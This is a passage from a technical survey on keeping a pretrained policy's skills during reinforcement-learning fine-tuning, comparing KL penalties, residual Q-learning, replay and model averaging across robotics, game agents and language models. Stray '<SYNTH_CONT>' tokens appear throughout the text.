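In the swimmer, the most extreme case, the policy trained on both rewards practically stopped swimming, and its basic reward fell from 346 to 2. Its total reward was still the highest that Wang and colleagues found for these weights, at −4 compared with −245 for the prior and −60 for the planner, because a swimmer that barely bends avoids nearly all of the add-on penalty. Even a method that recovered this policy perfectly would therefore fail to preserve the original task.

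Training on both rewards may have missed a better solution, such as a way to swim while keeping the first joint nearly straight. Wang and colleagues' own training settings worked badly on the basic task, so they had to use someone else's trained policy as the swimmer's prior.

The largest test used GT Sophy 1.0, an agent that had beaten some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent tends to cut across the grass at the edge of the track, so the add-on reward penalised leaving the course. Wang and colleagues had the agent's policy but not its original reward or value function.

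| | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off course per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Planner with log π | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Same, after updating its model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner removed about 95% of the off-course steps and made the laps 4% slower. Without log π, it left the track at the first corner and couldn't complete a lap. The log-probabilities were essential here, perhaps because the planner looks only 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds, ahead. The penalty for leaving the course provides no information about how to approach a corner several seconds away, while GT Sophy's log-probabilities already take that corner into account.

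The planner also coped with a moderate change in the environment. On softer tyres, GT Sophy's off-course steps rose to 131 per lap, but the planner's stayed at about 8, or 4 after it updated its model. In theory, log π becomes misleading when actions have new consequences. Here, either the change was too small to matter much or the planner corrected for it by replanning at every step.

Learning the same task was also difficult with residual Q-learning. The trained network only added corrections to GT Sophy's actions, and these started at zero, so the car initially drove as GT Sophy does. A warm-up phase trained only the value network, but after 2,000 laps of training the car could no longer finish a lap. After 80,000 laps it could finish, but it drove slowly and stayed near the middle of the track. Starting as a copy of the prior therefore doesn't by itself prevent a policy from losing its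 original ability early in training, even when the objective is correct in theory.

### Learning the added reward from interventions

In all of these tests, the researchers specified the add-on reward themselves. In *MEREQ*, Chen and colleagues instead infer it from when a person takes over from the robot. They assume that the person's reward is the prior policy's unknown reward plus a correction, estimate only the correction, and then apply residual Q-learning.

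One baseline in the *MEREQ* experiments shows what happens when the prior policy serves only as a starting point, although the experiments didn't test a KL penalty. This baseline estimates a person's whole reward from their interventions and trains on that estimate. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a bottle, a trained expert policy stood in for the person. After one round of training, the baseline needed as many interventions as a policy that had started from random weights. Its final average reward was −214, compared with −231 for the random start, −141 for *MEREQ* and −116 for the expert.

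The advantage of starting from the prior therefore disappeared quickly once the objective no longer referred to the prior. But the baseline also differs from *MEREQ* in that it has to estimate a larger reward from the same few interventions, and errors in that estimate probably explain part of the gap.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses residual Q-learning with an even simpler signal. A supervisor can only press an emergency stop, which ends the attempt and gives the policy a reward of −1. The method collects a batch of attempts, fine-tunes the policy, and uses the new policy as the prior for the next round.

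This repetition makes the original task count for less relative to the stop penalty each round, even though the weight on the prior's reward stays the same. If that weight is one and every round reaches its optimum, then after ten rounds the policy is optimal for roughly the original reward plus ten times the stop penalty, because each new prior already includes the penalties from earlier rounds. A weight above one would slow this shift.

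### A cloned prior that reverses the ranking

Residual Q-learning usually did better than the update penalty, but the update penalty did better on a simulated humanoid. The two rewards were again for moving along the x- and y-axes. Li and colleagues could not get GAIL to work on this robot, so they trained the imitation-learned prior by behavioural cloning, which fits the demonstrated actions directly.

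| | Basic reward | Add-on reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned prior | 4,874 | −25 | 4,849 |
| Residual Q-learning | 5,207 | 2,404 | 7,610 |
| Update penalty | 6,586 | 2,720 | 9,307 |
| Trained on both rewards | 5,403 | 369 | 5,772 |

Li and colleagues explain that a cloned policy is not soft-optimal, so its log-probabilities reflect the basic reward poorly. Residual Q-learning relies on them to represent that reward, while the update penalty uses them only to keep the policy near the prior. The explanation is plausible, because residual Q-learning also sums log π over all later steps, which amplifies any errors in it.

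The update penalty also raised the basic reward by 35%, which a penalty towards the prior can't explain. The add-on reward probably helped. The cloned prior's basic reward varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 2,297, as one would expect if the robot sometimes fell early. After fine-tuning with the update penalty, the standard deviation was 21. A robot that has fallen can't collect reward for moving along the y-axis, so the new objective also taught it to stay upright.

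The two rewards had perpendicular directions, but the add-on reward still contained information about the basic task. The same is true of the hopper, whose add-on reward is its height at each step. Most of that reward comes from staying upright until the end of the episode, and only a small part from jumping higher. Neither task is therefore a good test of what happens when the new objective carries no information about the old one. The parking task is a better test, since a car can avoid every line by staying away from the bays.

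The humanoid results also show that reference policies can be unreliable. The reference policy, trained on both rewards, had a total of 5,772, while fine-tuning a cloned prior reached 9,307. The reference was therefore far from optimal, and the loss of basic reward in a reference policy is only a rough guide to how much the best policy would give up. Li and colleagues say the cloned humanoid was the only case where the update penalty had the higher total, but their figures include another. With the prior from reinforcement learning, the update penalty reached 6,210 and residual Q-learning 6,127. That difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, and residual Q-learning kept much more of the basic reward (5,364 against 4,513).

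These experiments isolate the effects of some choices quite well. The parking task shows what happens when the value function omits later log-probabilities, and the cheetah task shows what happens when a policy that starts as the prior has no penalty. None of the experiments isolates orthogonality, because none keeps the penalty fixed while changing how much the add-on reward reflects performance on the original task. A parking experiment that did this would start every run from a copy of the prior, use the same β throughout, and, in half of the runs, add a bonus for reaching the bay.

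## Agents pre-trained on recorded data and then fine-tuned online

Many agents learn first from recorded data and then from online interaction. The first stage may imitate demonstrations (behavioural cloning) or use offline reinforcement learning, which estimates values from recorded actions and rewards. The second stage usually aims to raise the score on a task whose reward the experimenter knows, often the task shown in the recordings, and not to preserve other abilities.

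This limits what such experiments can show about an orthogonal add-on objective. Losing a skill counts only if it lowers the score, and then the reward pushes the agent to relearn the skill, which an orthogonal add-on reward would not do. A weak penalty can also lead to a higher score for a reason unrelated to forgetting, because it lets the agent move further from a mediocre prior. But some of these experiments track the loss of a skill during training much more closely than the work on policy customization does, and they compare penalties applied to different states.

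### Update and reward penalties on recorded data

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) was the first paper to compare the two penalties directly. Its framework, BRAC, trains only on a fixed dataset. A Q-network tends to overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, and without new experience the agent can't discover the error. BRAC therefore penalises divergence from the policy that collected the data. Wu and colleagues call the reward penalty a "value penalty" and the update penalty "policy regularization".

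They collected 20 datasets of a million steps each on four simulated robots, using partially trained policies, most of them with added noise. For each method, they used the best of 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. They found the best combination by running the trained policies in the simulator, which someone limited to recorded data couldn't do. The reward penalty scored slightly higher in most cases, whichever of four divergence measures they used, but it was slightly more sensitive to these settings.

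Leaving out later divergence did much more harm in the parking experiment than in Wu and colleagues' work, probably because only log π represented the parking task. Wu and colleagues used a single reward, which both Q-functions included, so their updates still accounted for future success even though the penalty left out future divergence.

*FOCAL* (2020), which learns several related tasks from recorded data, later got a different result. On complex tasks such as the Ant, the reward penalty usually needed an extremely large coefficient to converge. With that coefficient, the Q-values became hugely negative and the gradients exploded, while the update penalty kept the Q-values close to the true returns. This result supports the idea that log π inside the reward makes a Q-function hard to learn, which is also the best explanation for the car that never parked. However, *BRAC+* (2021) proves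 that, under mild assumptions, the learned Q-values can diverge with the update penalty too.

Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, used the update penalty for agents that continue to learn online. In each state, the best policy within a given divergence of the data is proportional to

$$\pi_\beta(a|s)\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here π_β is the policy that produced the data, and the advantage A is how much better an action is than the current policy's average. AWAC draws actions from its stored experience and trains the policy to imitate them with weight exp(A/λ), without ever computing π_β. At λ = 1, an action with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as an average one.

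Nair and colleagues avoided explicitly modeling the behavior policy π_β because such models fit the data worse and worse as new experience arrived. On a simulated cheetah, a method that relied on such a model improved very slowly online. Loosening its constraint made the score drop at the start of fine-tuning. Soft actor-critic had the same drop, even when it started from a cloned policy.

AWAC did well on tasks where a simulated five-fingered hand gets a reward only for success. Starting with 25 human demonstrations and 500 episodes from a cloned policy, it learned to rotate a pen after 120,000 online steps, equivalent to 20 minutes of practice. Most other methods could not learn to open a door or move a ball in the time available. AWAC also improved steadily on three real robots.

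AWAC's reference policy, π_β, changes during training because it is a mixture of all the policies that contributed to the stored experience. If the store starts with 525 episodes and the agent adds 4,725, 90% of the reference comes from fine-tuning. The constraint then limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from the prior, so AWAC's success is not evidence that an update penalty preserves a skill the reward ignores. *Residual Q-Learning*, in contrast, kept the prior fixed and left the basic reward out of the Q-function.

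### How a skill disappears before the agent needs it

An agent can lose a skill simply because it doesn't get to use that skill early in fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) divides the states of a task into those close to the start and those the agent can reach only by getting through the close ones. Early in fine-tuning, nearly all of the agent's experience comes from the close states. Each update changes weights that the network also uses in the far states, and the agent gets little new experience there to correct any loss of skill.

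One of their toy examples has only two parameters, w and b. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and walks right with probability σ(wo + b), where o is the observation and σ turns any number into a probability. The prior policy was trained only on the way back.

Suppose c = 0.1, and training from w = b = 0 has lowered the probability of walking right on the way back to 2%. Gradient descent changes b ten times as much as w, so the agent has mostly learned to walk left whatever it observes. Training it to walk right 98% of the time on the way out then raises b, which makes it walk right 98% of the time on the way back too. With c = 1, the same training would not change its behavior on the way back, because the gradients for the way out and the way back are perpendicular. Wołczyk and colleagues ran this example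 and saw more forgetting when c was smaller and when the apple was further away.

They describe two situations in which this happens to larger agents. In the first, the prior never learned the close states. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, they trained a prior only from the seventh room onwards and then fine-tuned it on the whole game. For a simulated robot arm, the prior could do the last two stages of a four-stage sequence (pulling out a peg and pushing an object around a wall) but not the first two (hammering and pushing). In the second situation, the prior imitates an expert that can do the whole task, but small errors stop it from getting far. Their example is a model that plays the dungeon game NetHack by imitating AutoAscend, a rule-based program, but rarely leaves the first level.

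The agents lost the old skills quickly in both situations. The robot's success on the last stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, although the policy still gave high probability to the prior's actions in some states. In Montezuma's Revenge, success in the seventh room dropped until the agent began to reach that room again, after about 20 million steps, and never fully recovered. During those 20 million steps, the reward was orthogonal to the old skill because it gave the agent no information about how to handle that room. An added reward that never depends on the old skill would have made the loss permanent.

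Forgetting depended on the order of the stages. When Wołczyk and colleagues put the two known stages first, the robot forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did about as well as methods designed to prevent forgetting. When those stages came later, the robot did forget, even though the network received the number of the current stage and had a separate output layer for each, so being able to tell the stages apart was not enough to prevent forgetting.

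### The agent's own states or stored states

Wołczyk and colleagues tested two KL penalties that differ only in the states they cover:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first penalty, known as *kickstarting*, averages the forward KL over the states that the agent visits during fine-tuning. The second averages it over a set B of stored states in which the prior is competent. Both, like the update penalty, leave later divergence out of the value function.

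In the apple example, nearly all the states the agent visits at first are on the way out. In those states, the first penalty pulls the agent back towards walking left, as the prior does, which is the wrong direction. It does not help the agent on the way back. The second penalty applies only on the way back, so the agent is free to learn the way out. The two parameters can represent both skills, since with w = −40 and b = 0 the agent walks in the correct direction 98% of the time on both the way out and the way back.

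The larger experiments had the same outcome. Wołczyk and colleagues write that the own-state penalty failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm, but they give no figures. With the stored-state penalty, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, while plain fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch. The table below shows how much the prior's skill at the last stage helped as the researchers added more unfamiliar stages before the known ones. 0 means the agent learned no faster than an untrained network, and 1 means it succeeded from the beginning.

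| Unfamiliar stages first | Plain fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Stored-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the network's weights, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more to the prior policy. It needs no stored states during fine-tuning, but it protected the skill less well than the stored-state penalty. That penalty used 10,000 samples here. With only 100, it kept most of its benefit, although the skill dipped more at first.

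In NetHack, the own-state penalty did best.

| | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5,218 | |
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Stored-state penalty | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Own-state penalty | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning lost 88% of the prior's score even though that score was the training objective. The penalty on the agent's own states could work because the prior was already fairly good on the first level, so pulling the agent towards it there did not interfere with learning.

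The difference between the two penalties may also be due to the coefficients Wołczyk and colleagues chose. The own-state penalty's coefficient started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps, so the agent became increasingly free to improve on the prior. The stored-state penalty's coefficient stayed at 2. The researchers also turned off the entropy bonus in the runs designed to prevent forgetting, which may explain a small part of the gap between those runs and plain fine-tuning.

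Starting the agent as a copy of the prior probably mattered as well. Hambro and colleagues had earlier trained an agent from scratch with a penalty computed on the states it visited, and it scored only 2,090 points, though their cloned policy was also much weaker.

The most relevant NetHack test for an orthogonal objective involves Sokoban, a puzzle deeper in the dungeon where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving it earns no immediate points but unlocks equipment that helps much later. Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games when AutoAscend reached the puzzle and let each agent continue from there. Agents trained with plain fine-tuning forgot how to solve it. Agents trained with the own-state penalty had trouble keeping the skill, because their own games contained no Sokoban levels early in training. Agents trained with the stored-state penalty kept rehearsing the puzzle on AutoAscend's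 games.

In full games, however, only the agent with the own-state penalty made any progress on Sokoban, averaging a score of 0.04, presumably because it got deep enough to reach it more often. A low score in full games can therefore mean that an agent rarely reached Sokoban, even if it kept the skill.

To preserve skills that the new task doesn't exercise, someone who fine-tunes for an orthogonal objective therefore has to know which states call for those skills, have stored data from them, and trust the prior there. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that these states may be hard to identify, and that any of these methods can do harm if the prior is poor.

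### Why the penalty worked in Minecraft

The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* is a well-known success of a KL penalty toward a frozen prior. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) first trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, and then videos of the early game. Finally, they fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, rewarding it for each item on the way, from logs and planks through iron to diamonds.

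With the penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal reached these milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that the agent forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop logs.

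This looks like the situation in Montezuma's Revenge, where the own-state penalty failed, except that the Minecraft prior had learned from people who played the game from the beginning. Its behaviour in the early states was already useful, so penalizing departures from it did little harm there. The steps also overlap. Making a crafting table uses much the same menus as making a pickaxe, so a penalty applied while the agent makes the table probably also preserves some of the behaviour it needs to make the pickaxe.

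Every skill on the way to the pickaxe also eventually earned a reward, so the penalty only had to keep each skill likely enough for the agent to try it when it could. An agent that smelts iron 1% of the time when it has ore and a furnace will need about 100 such opportunities to discover the reward. If the probability is one in a million, the agent may never discover it.

A KL penalty can't preserve a tendency that the prior hardly has. Baker and colleagues saw this when they skipped the extra training on early-game videos. The fine-tuned agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron. They attribute this to the prior being too unlikely to smelt iron. The Minecraft score is also weak evidence about skills outside the rewarded sequence. For example, the original model could make dyes from flowers, and an agent that forgot how would have lost no reward.

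### Continuing on the same task

Recent work on offline-to-online learning mostly focuses on which source of earlier knowledge to protect. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) splits the result of fine-tuning into three parts: the starting level, the worst drop below it, and the recovery from the lowest score to the highest. The starting level is the prior's score or the average score in the recorded data, whichever is higher. If it is 60 and the agent falls to 40 before reaching 90, the drop is 20 and the recovery is 50. The agent can recover because fine-tuning rewards the same task. If the added reward were orthogonal to that task, the agent might not regain the 20 points.

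They tested 63 combinations of task, dataset and pre-training method, with 10 runs each. In 32 of these, the prior clearly outscored the data, and methods that protect the prior did better in 24 of those. In another 23, the data outscored the prior, and methods that reuse the data did better in 19 of those. Counting the cases where prior and data were about equal, the prediction was right in 45 of the 63 and the opposite of what happened in only three.

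Li, Ni and colleagues protected the prior by letting it collect new data before the first update, or by keeping the offline algorithm's own regularisation. Neither method compares the policy with a frozen copy, so the results support protecting a good prior but don't test a KL penalty. Like a stored-state penalty, reusing the recorded data can refresh skills that the agent isn't currently practising, but it also requires recorded rewards, which are usually missing in policy customization.

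If the add-on reward barely rises, the cause may also be a prior that was trained offline for too long. In that case, weakening the KL penalty wouldn't help. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that continuing offline training after the score has levelled off reduces the share of active units in the network, and that policies trained offline for one or two million steps then improved little online. The paper's proposed remedy, REFIT, trains a fresh network to imitate the old policy before fine-tuning.

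### Robots that follow written instructions

The experiments closest to adding an orthogonal objective use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, fine-tuned such models on a series of tasks, then tested them again on the earlier tasks and on tasks never used for fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the models had no access to earlier tasks or their data. The reward was 1 for completing the current instruction and 0 otherwise, so it didn't measure performance on the old tasks.

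Plain fine-tuning had no mechanism to prevent forgetting. It used GRPO, which learns from the model's current behaviour, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. Each cell below gives three values in percentage points: the final average success rate on all the training tasks, forgetting (negative if old tasks improved), and the change on tasks not used for fine-tuning.

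| | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.2 / 0.3 / +5.6 | 93.2 / 1.0 / +5.8 | 89.8 / −2.4 / +3.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.1 / 0.7 / +1.1 | 82.6 / 0.1 / +5.6 | 86.6 / 0.8 / +3.1 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 / 0.6 / −2.3 | 88.8 / 4.5 / +7.1 | 88.8 / −0.2 / −0.1 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 73.4 / 4.7 / +3.7 | 89.1 / 0.8 / +5.2 | 87.6 / 0.7 / +1.3 |

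Plain fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting and had the highest final success of these methods in all three groups. The weight penalty lowered success by 3 to 15 points without consistently reducing forgetting. Dark Experience Replay is the closest of these methods to a stored-state KL penalty, because in its original form it trains a network to reproduce its earlier outputs on stored inputs. It didn't reliably reduce forgetting either, although some of the smaller differences are uncertain with three runs per method.

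This is almost the opposite of what Wołczyk and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues attribute their result to combining a large pre-trained model, LoRA and learning from current behaviour. They report that removing any of the three significantly increased forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues used much smaller networks and say they did not study models with over a billion parameters or methods that train only some of the weights.

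The tasks were also easier to combine. Before fine-tuning, the models already completed 57%, 56% and 83% of attempts in the three groups, so they needed smaller changes than a robot arm that couldn't use a hammer. The tasks probably share skills such as reaching and grasping, which would explain why success also rose on tasks that the models had not practised. If they do, a reward for one instruction can maintain skills that another instruction needs, even though it doesn't measure the other task.

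Researchers still disagree about whether pretrained vision-language-action models need extra protection against forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that they forget little, while *CRL-VLA* (2026) reports that a specially designed regulariser with two value networks reduces forgetting and outperforms existing methods. A harder test would fine-tune a robot only on opening drawers, with and without a KL penalty on stored pouring states, and then check whether it can still pour a drink.

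## Language models: changing the penalty and testing other abilities

In language-model training, the KL penalty is normally

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]$$

where x is a prompt and p is the distribution of training prompts. As in the earlier example of arithmetic and translation, the penalty protects abilities that these prompts don't exercise only indirectly, by limiting how the shared parameters change.

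That limit can be very loose. Suppose training shifts a shared parameter and raises the probability of the rewarded answer on the training prompts from 50% to 57%, a change of 0.3 in log-odds and a divergence of 0.011 nats. If translation is ten times as sensitive to the parameter, the log-odds of a correct translation fall by 3, and accuracy drops from 95% to 49%. The divergence on translation prompts is 0.87 nats, but the penalty includes only the 0.011 nats on the training prompts. A larger coefficient would discourage this shift, but it would equally discourage one that brought the same improvement on the training prompts without harming translation.

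### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The best-known test of a larger KL coefficient is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired labellers, then used PPO to maximise a learned reward based on the labellers' preferences, with a KL penalty toward the model from the first stage. The 31,000 prompts for PPO came from customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

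The resulting model was worse than GPT-3 at several standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax* because it comes with training a model to do what people want. They also trained a version with ordinary pre-training text mixed into the PPO stage. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

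| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | PPO with KL penalty | Same, plus pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the performance loss came before PPO, while the model was learning to imitate the labellers. On HellaSwag, the model lost its five points during imitation and regained some of them under PPO. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 during imitation, then only a little further, to 13.1, under PPO. Even a perfect penalty toward the imitation model would not have reversed these losses, because that model had already suffered them. On SQuADv2 and translation, however, most of the loss came during PPO, despite the penalty. This breakdown is approximate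 because the tested imitation model was not quite the one PPO started from, which was trained for fewer passes over the data and with some pre-training text mixed in.

Ouyang and colleagues then tried to reverse the drops in performance by changing only the penalty. On their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), they made GPT-3 itself the reference and raised the coefficient as far as 2.0, a hundred times its default. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Since GPT-3 could do both tasks, staying close to it on customers' prompts evidently did not keep the model close enough on the reading tasks.

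Mixing in pre-training text worked much better. This version adds to the objective the average log-probability that the new model gives to such text. If D is the distribution of the text and H(D) its entropy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\log\hat\pi(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\hat\pi) - H(D)$$

H(D) doesn't depend on the model, so the added term is a forward KL penalty on text from outside the training task. It resembles the stored-state penalty that preserved the robot arm's skills in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments. The model trains on a broad sample of text, including the kinds of passages needed for reading comprehension, while PPO changes how it answers customers. Once the weight on this term reached 20, the smallest model recovered its losses on DROP and SQuADv2. A weight of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes, and the labellers liked the results about as much as before.

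Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the pre-training data is critical for keeping the old abilities. This is probably right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the added term also reverses the direction of the divergence and pulls the model toward real text rather than toward GPT-3's predictions. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require two runs with the same reverse KL penalty toward GPT-3, one applying it on customers' prompts and the other on prompts from other tasks.

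A KL penalty on other prompts needs no reward or correct answers, because the frozen model supplies the target probabilities. In the example with the shared parameter, including translation prompts would add 0.87 nats to the penalty for the harmful shift and nothing for the harmless one. As with stored states, it is hard to know which prompts to include. Pre-training text partly avoids this problem because it includes a little of almost every kind of text.

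It also covers things nobody wants to keep. In one truthfulness test, the prompt instructed the model to decline to comment unless it was certain of the answer. The largest PPO model avoided false answers 94% of the time. With pre-training text mixed in, the figure was 61%, closer to GPT-3's 44%. Training on web text may have restored some of GPT-3's tendency to repeat common myths.

The mixture did not stop the losses completely either. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Adding the pre-training text also doubled the training time. They still needed the KL penalty for its original purpose, limiting over-optimisation of the learned reward. With the pre-training text included, labellers rated the answers best at a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at both 0 and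 2.

### Averaging the models or training on both objectives

Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the tax with fewer resources. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared a wide range of methods and singled out *model averaging*, which takes a weighted average of the network's parameters before and after fine-tuning. Averaging changes the shared parameters directly, so it affects every prompt and doesn't require a list of abilities to preserve.

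In the earlier example, averaging the two models equally would halve the shift. The probability of the rewarded answer would fall from 57% to 54%, but translation accuracy would rise from 49% to 81%. Averaging would therefore recover about 70% of the lost accuracy while giving up only half of the gain in probability. This is possible only because accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster as the shift grows.

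Lin and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of averaging to the greater variety of features in an averaged network when the two tasks share a feature space. Their method gives different layers different averaging weights, chosen to maximise the alignment reward for a given overall loss of other abilities. On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, they report a consistently better trade-off than with one weight for all layers.

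Another option is to keep training on the old objective. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that training on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards gives a worse trade-off than training on both together, because the model gradually forgets the first stage during the second. In experiments, their joint method did better with a similar amount of compute. Like mixing in pre-training text, joint training requires data for the original task, which someone who downloads a finished model often doesn't have.

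### Q-Adapter

*Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies residual Q-learning to this situation. It starts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released without the reward used to train it, and customises the model to a new set of human preferences. The unknown reward corresponds to the basic reward r, and the new preferences correspond to r_R.

Residual Q-learning normally needs a known add-on reward, but here the only data are pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, an answer with a total reward 2 points higher than another will win 88% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues rearrange the equation for the residual Q_R so that it gives r_R in terms of Q_R and the original model's log-probabilities. They substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust Q_R until the preferred answers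 get the higher total rewards, without training a separate reward model. An extra term keeps the implied rewards from growing without limit.

The original model stays frozen, and a LoRA adapter represents Q_R. The system chooses each token by combining the adapter's output with log π from the original model.

For the main test, Li, Zhang and colleagues customised the model to preferences in four domains: academic, business, entertainment and literature. They compared *Q-Adapter* with four ways of fine-tuning the model, all through LoRA:

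- imitation of the preferred answers;
- replay, which also imitates the original model's own answers to the training prompts;
- PPO with a KL penalty;
- DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs and has the same KL-penalised objective built in.

The table gives averages over the four domains, calculated from their results. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a method's answers in the new domain to the imitation model's.

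| | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Preferred to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7 | 84.5 | 79.2 | |
| *Q-Adapter* | 66.6 | 77.9 | 69.1 | 57.9% |
| Replay | 64.8 | 76.3 | 65.3 | 51.1% |
| Imitation | 63.5 | 72.9 | 62.4 | |
| DPO | 61.8 | 73.9 | 63.6 | 51.3% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 62.1 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 51.0% |

*Q-Adapter* kept more of all three abilities and learned the new preferences best, so it didn't preserve the old abilities simply by learning less. DPO kept about as much as imitation, even though DPO has a built-in penalty and imitation doesn't.

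The averages for PPO are misleading because a single domain accounts for most of the loss. In the business domain, PPO's GSM8K score fell to 23 and its IFEval score to 10. Its new answers there also lost to those from imitation, so the training probably failed. In the other three domains, PPO averaged 64.4 on MMLU, 75.0 on GSM8K and 65.9 on IFEval, close to the scores for replay.

In theory, a KL-penalised objective and residual Q-learning have the same optimum if the weights match. The advantage of *Q-Adapter* must therefore come from something else, such as different weights, incomplete training or the way the networks behave on other prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues favour the last explanation. They point out that the usual constraint applies only to the training data, so a model can still forget much of its knowledge, whereas *Q-Adapter* uses the intact original model at every token.

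*Q-Adapter* consults the original model but still lost 6.6 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on IFEval, about 60% of what imitation lost. This is probably because the adapter is a neural network trained only on the new preferences. To leave arithmetic unchanged, Q_R would have to be constant across the possible next tokens in arithmetic problems, and training doesn't ensure this. Small errors can matter because most of the experiments gave log π a weight of only 0.01. If the temperature had the same value, an error of 0.01 in Q_R would shift the log-odds between two tokens by 1.

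The benchmarks are also an imprecise measure of the basic reward. Llama learned most of its knowledge and arithmetic by predicting text, before any preference training. But the theory assumes that the model is soft-optimal for some reward, and Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many available models were trained in other ways.

*Q-Adapter* includes a second test with a better-defined original task, in which Llama was trained on preferences for helpful answers and then customised to preferences for harmless ones. The method did well on both, replay was comparable, and DPO did less well. PPO was left out because its training was hard to keep stable. Giving log π more weight generally preserved more helpfulness, as the theory predicts, but training became unstable at a weight of 0.1. The two objectives are not orthogonal, though, because refusing a request can be safer but less helpful.

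### When the applied penalty is not the intended one

The penalty can also differ from its formula on the training prompts themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found such a mismatch in GRPO, the algorithm behind much of the recent training on mathematics. For each sampled token a, GRPO subtracts a multiple of

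$$k_3 = y - \log y - 1, \qquad y = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a|s)}$$

Averaged over the new policy's tokens, k₃ equals the reverse KL divergence. But training uses the gradient of this quantity, and GRPO computes the gradient as if the choice of tokens did not depend on the policy. The gradient of k₃ for a fixed token is (1 − y)∇log π̂(a|s). When the policy has just produced the samples, averaging gives

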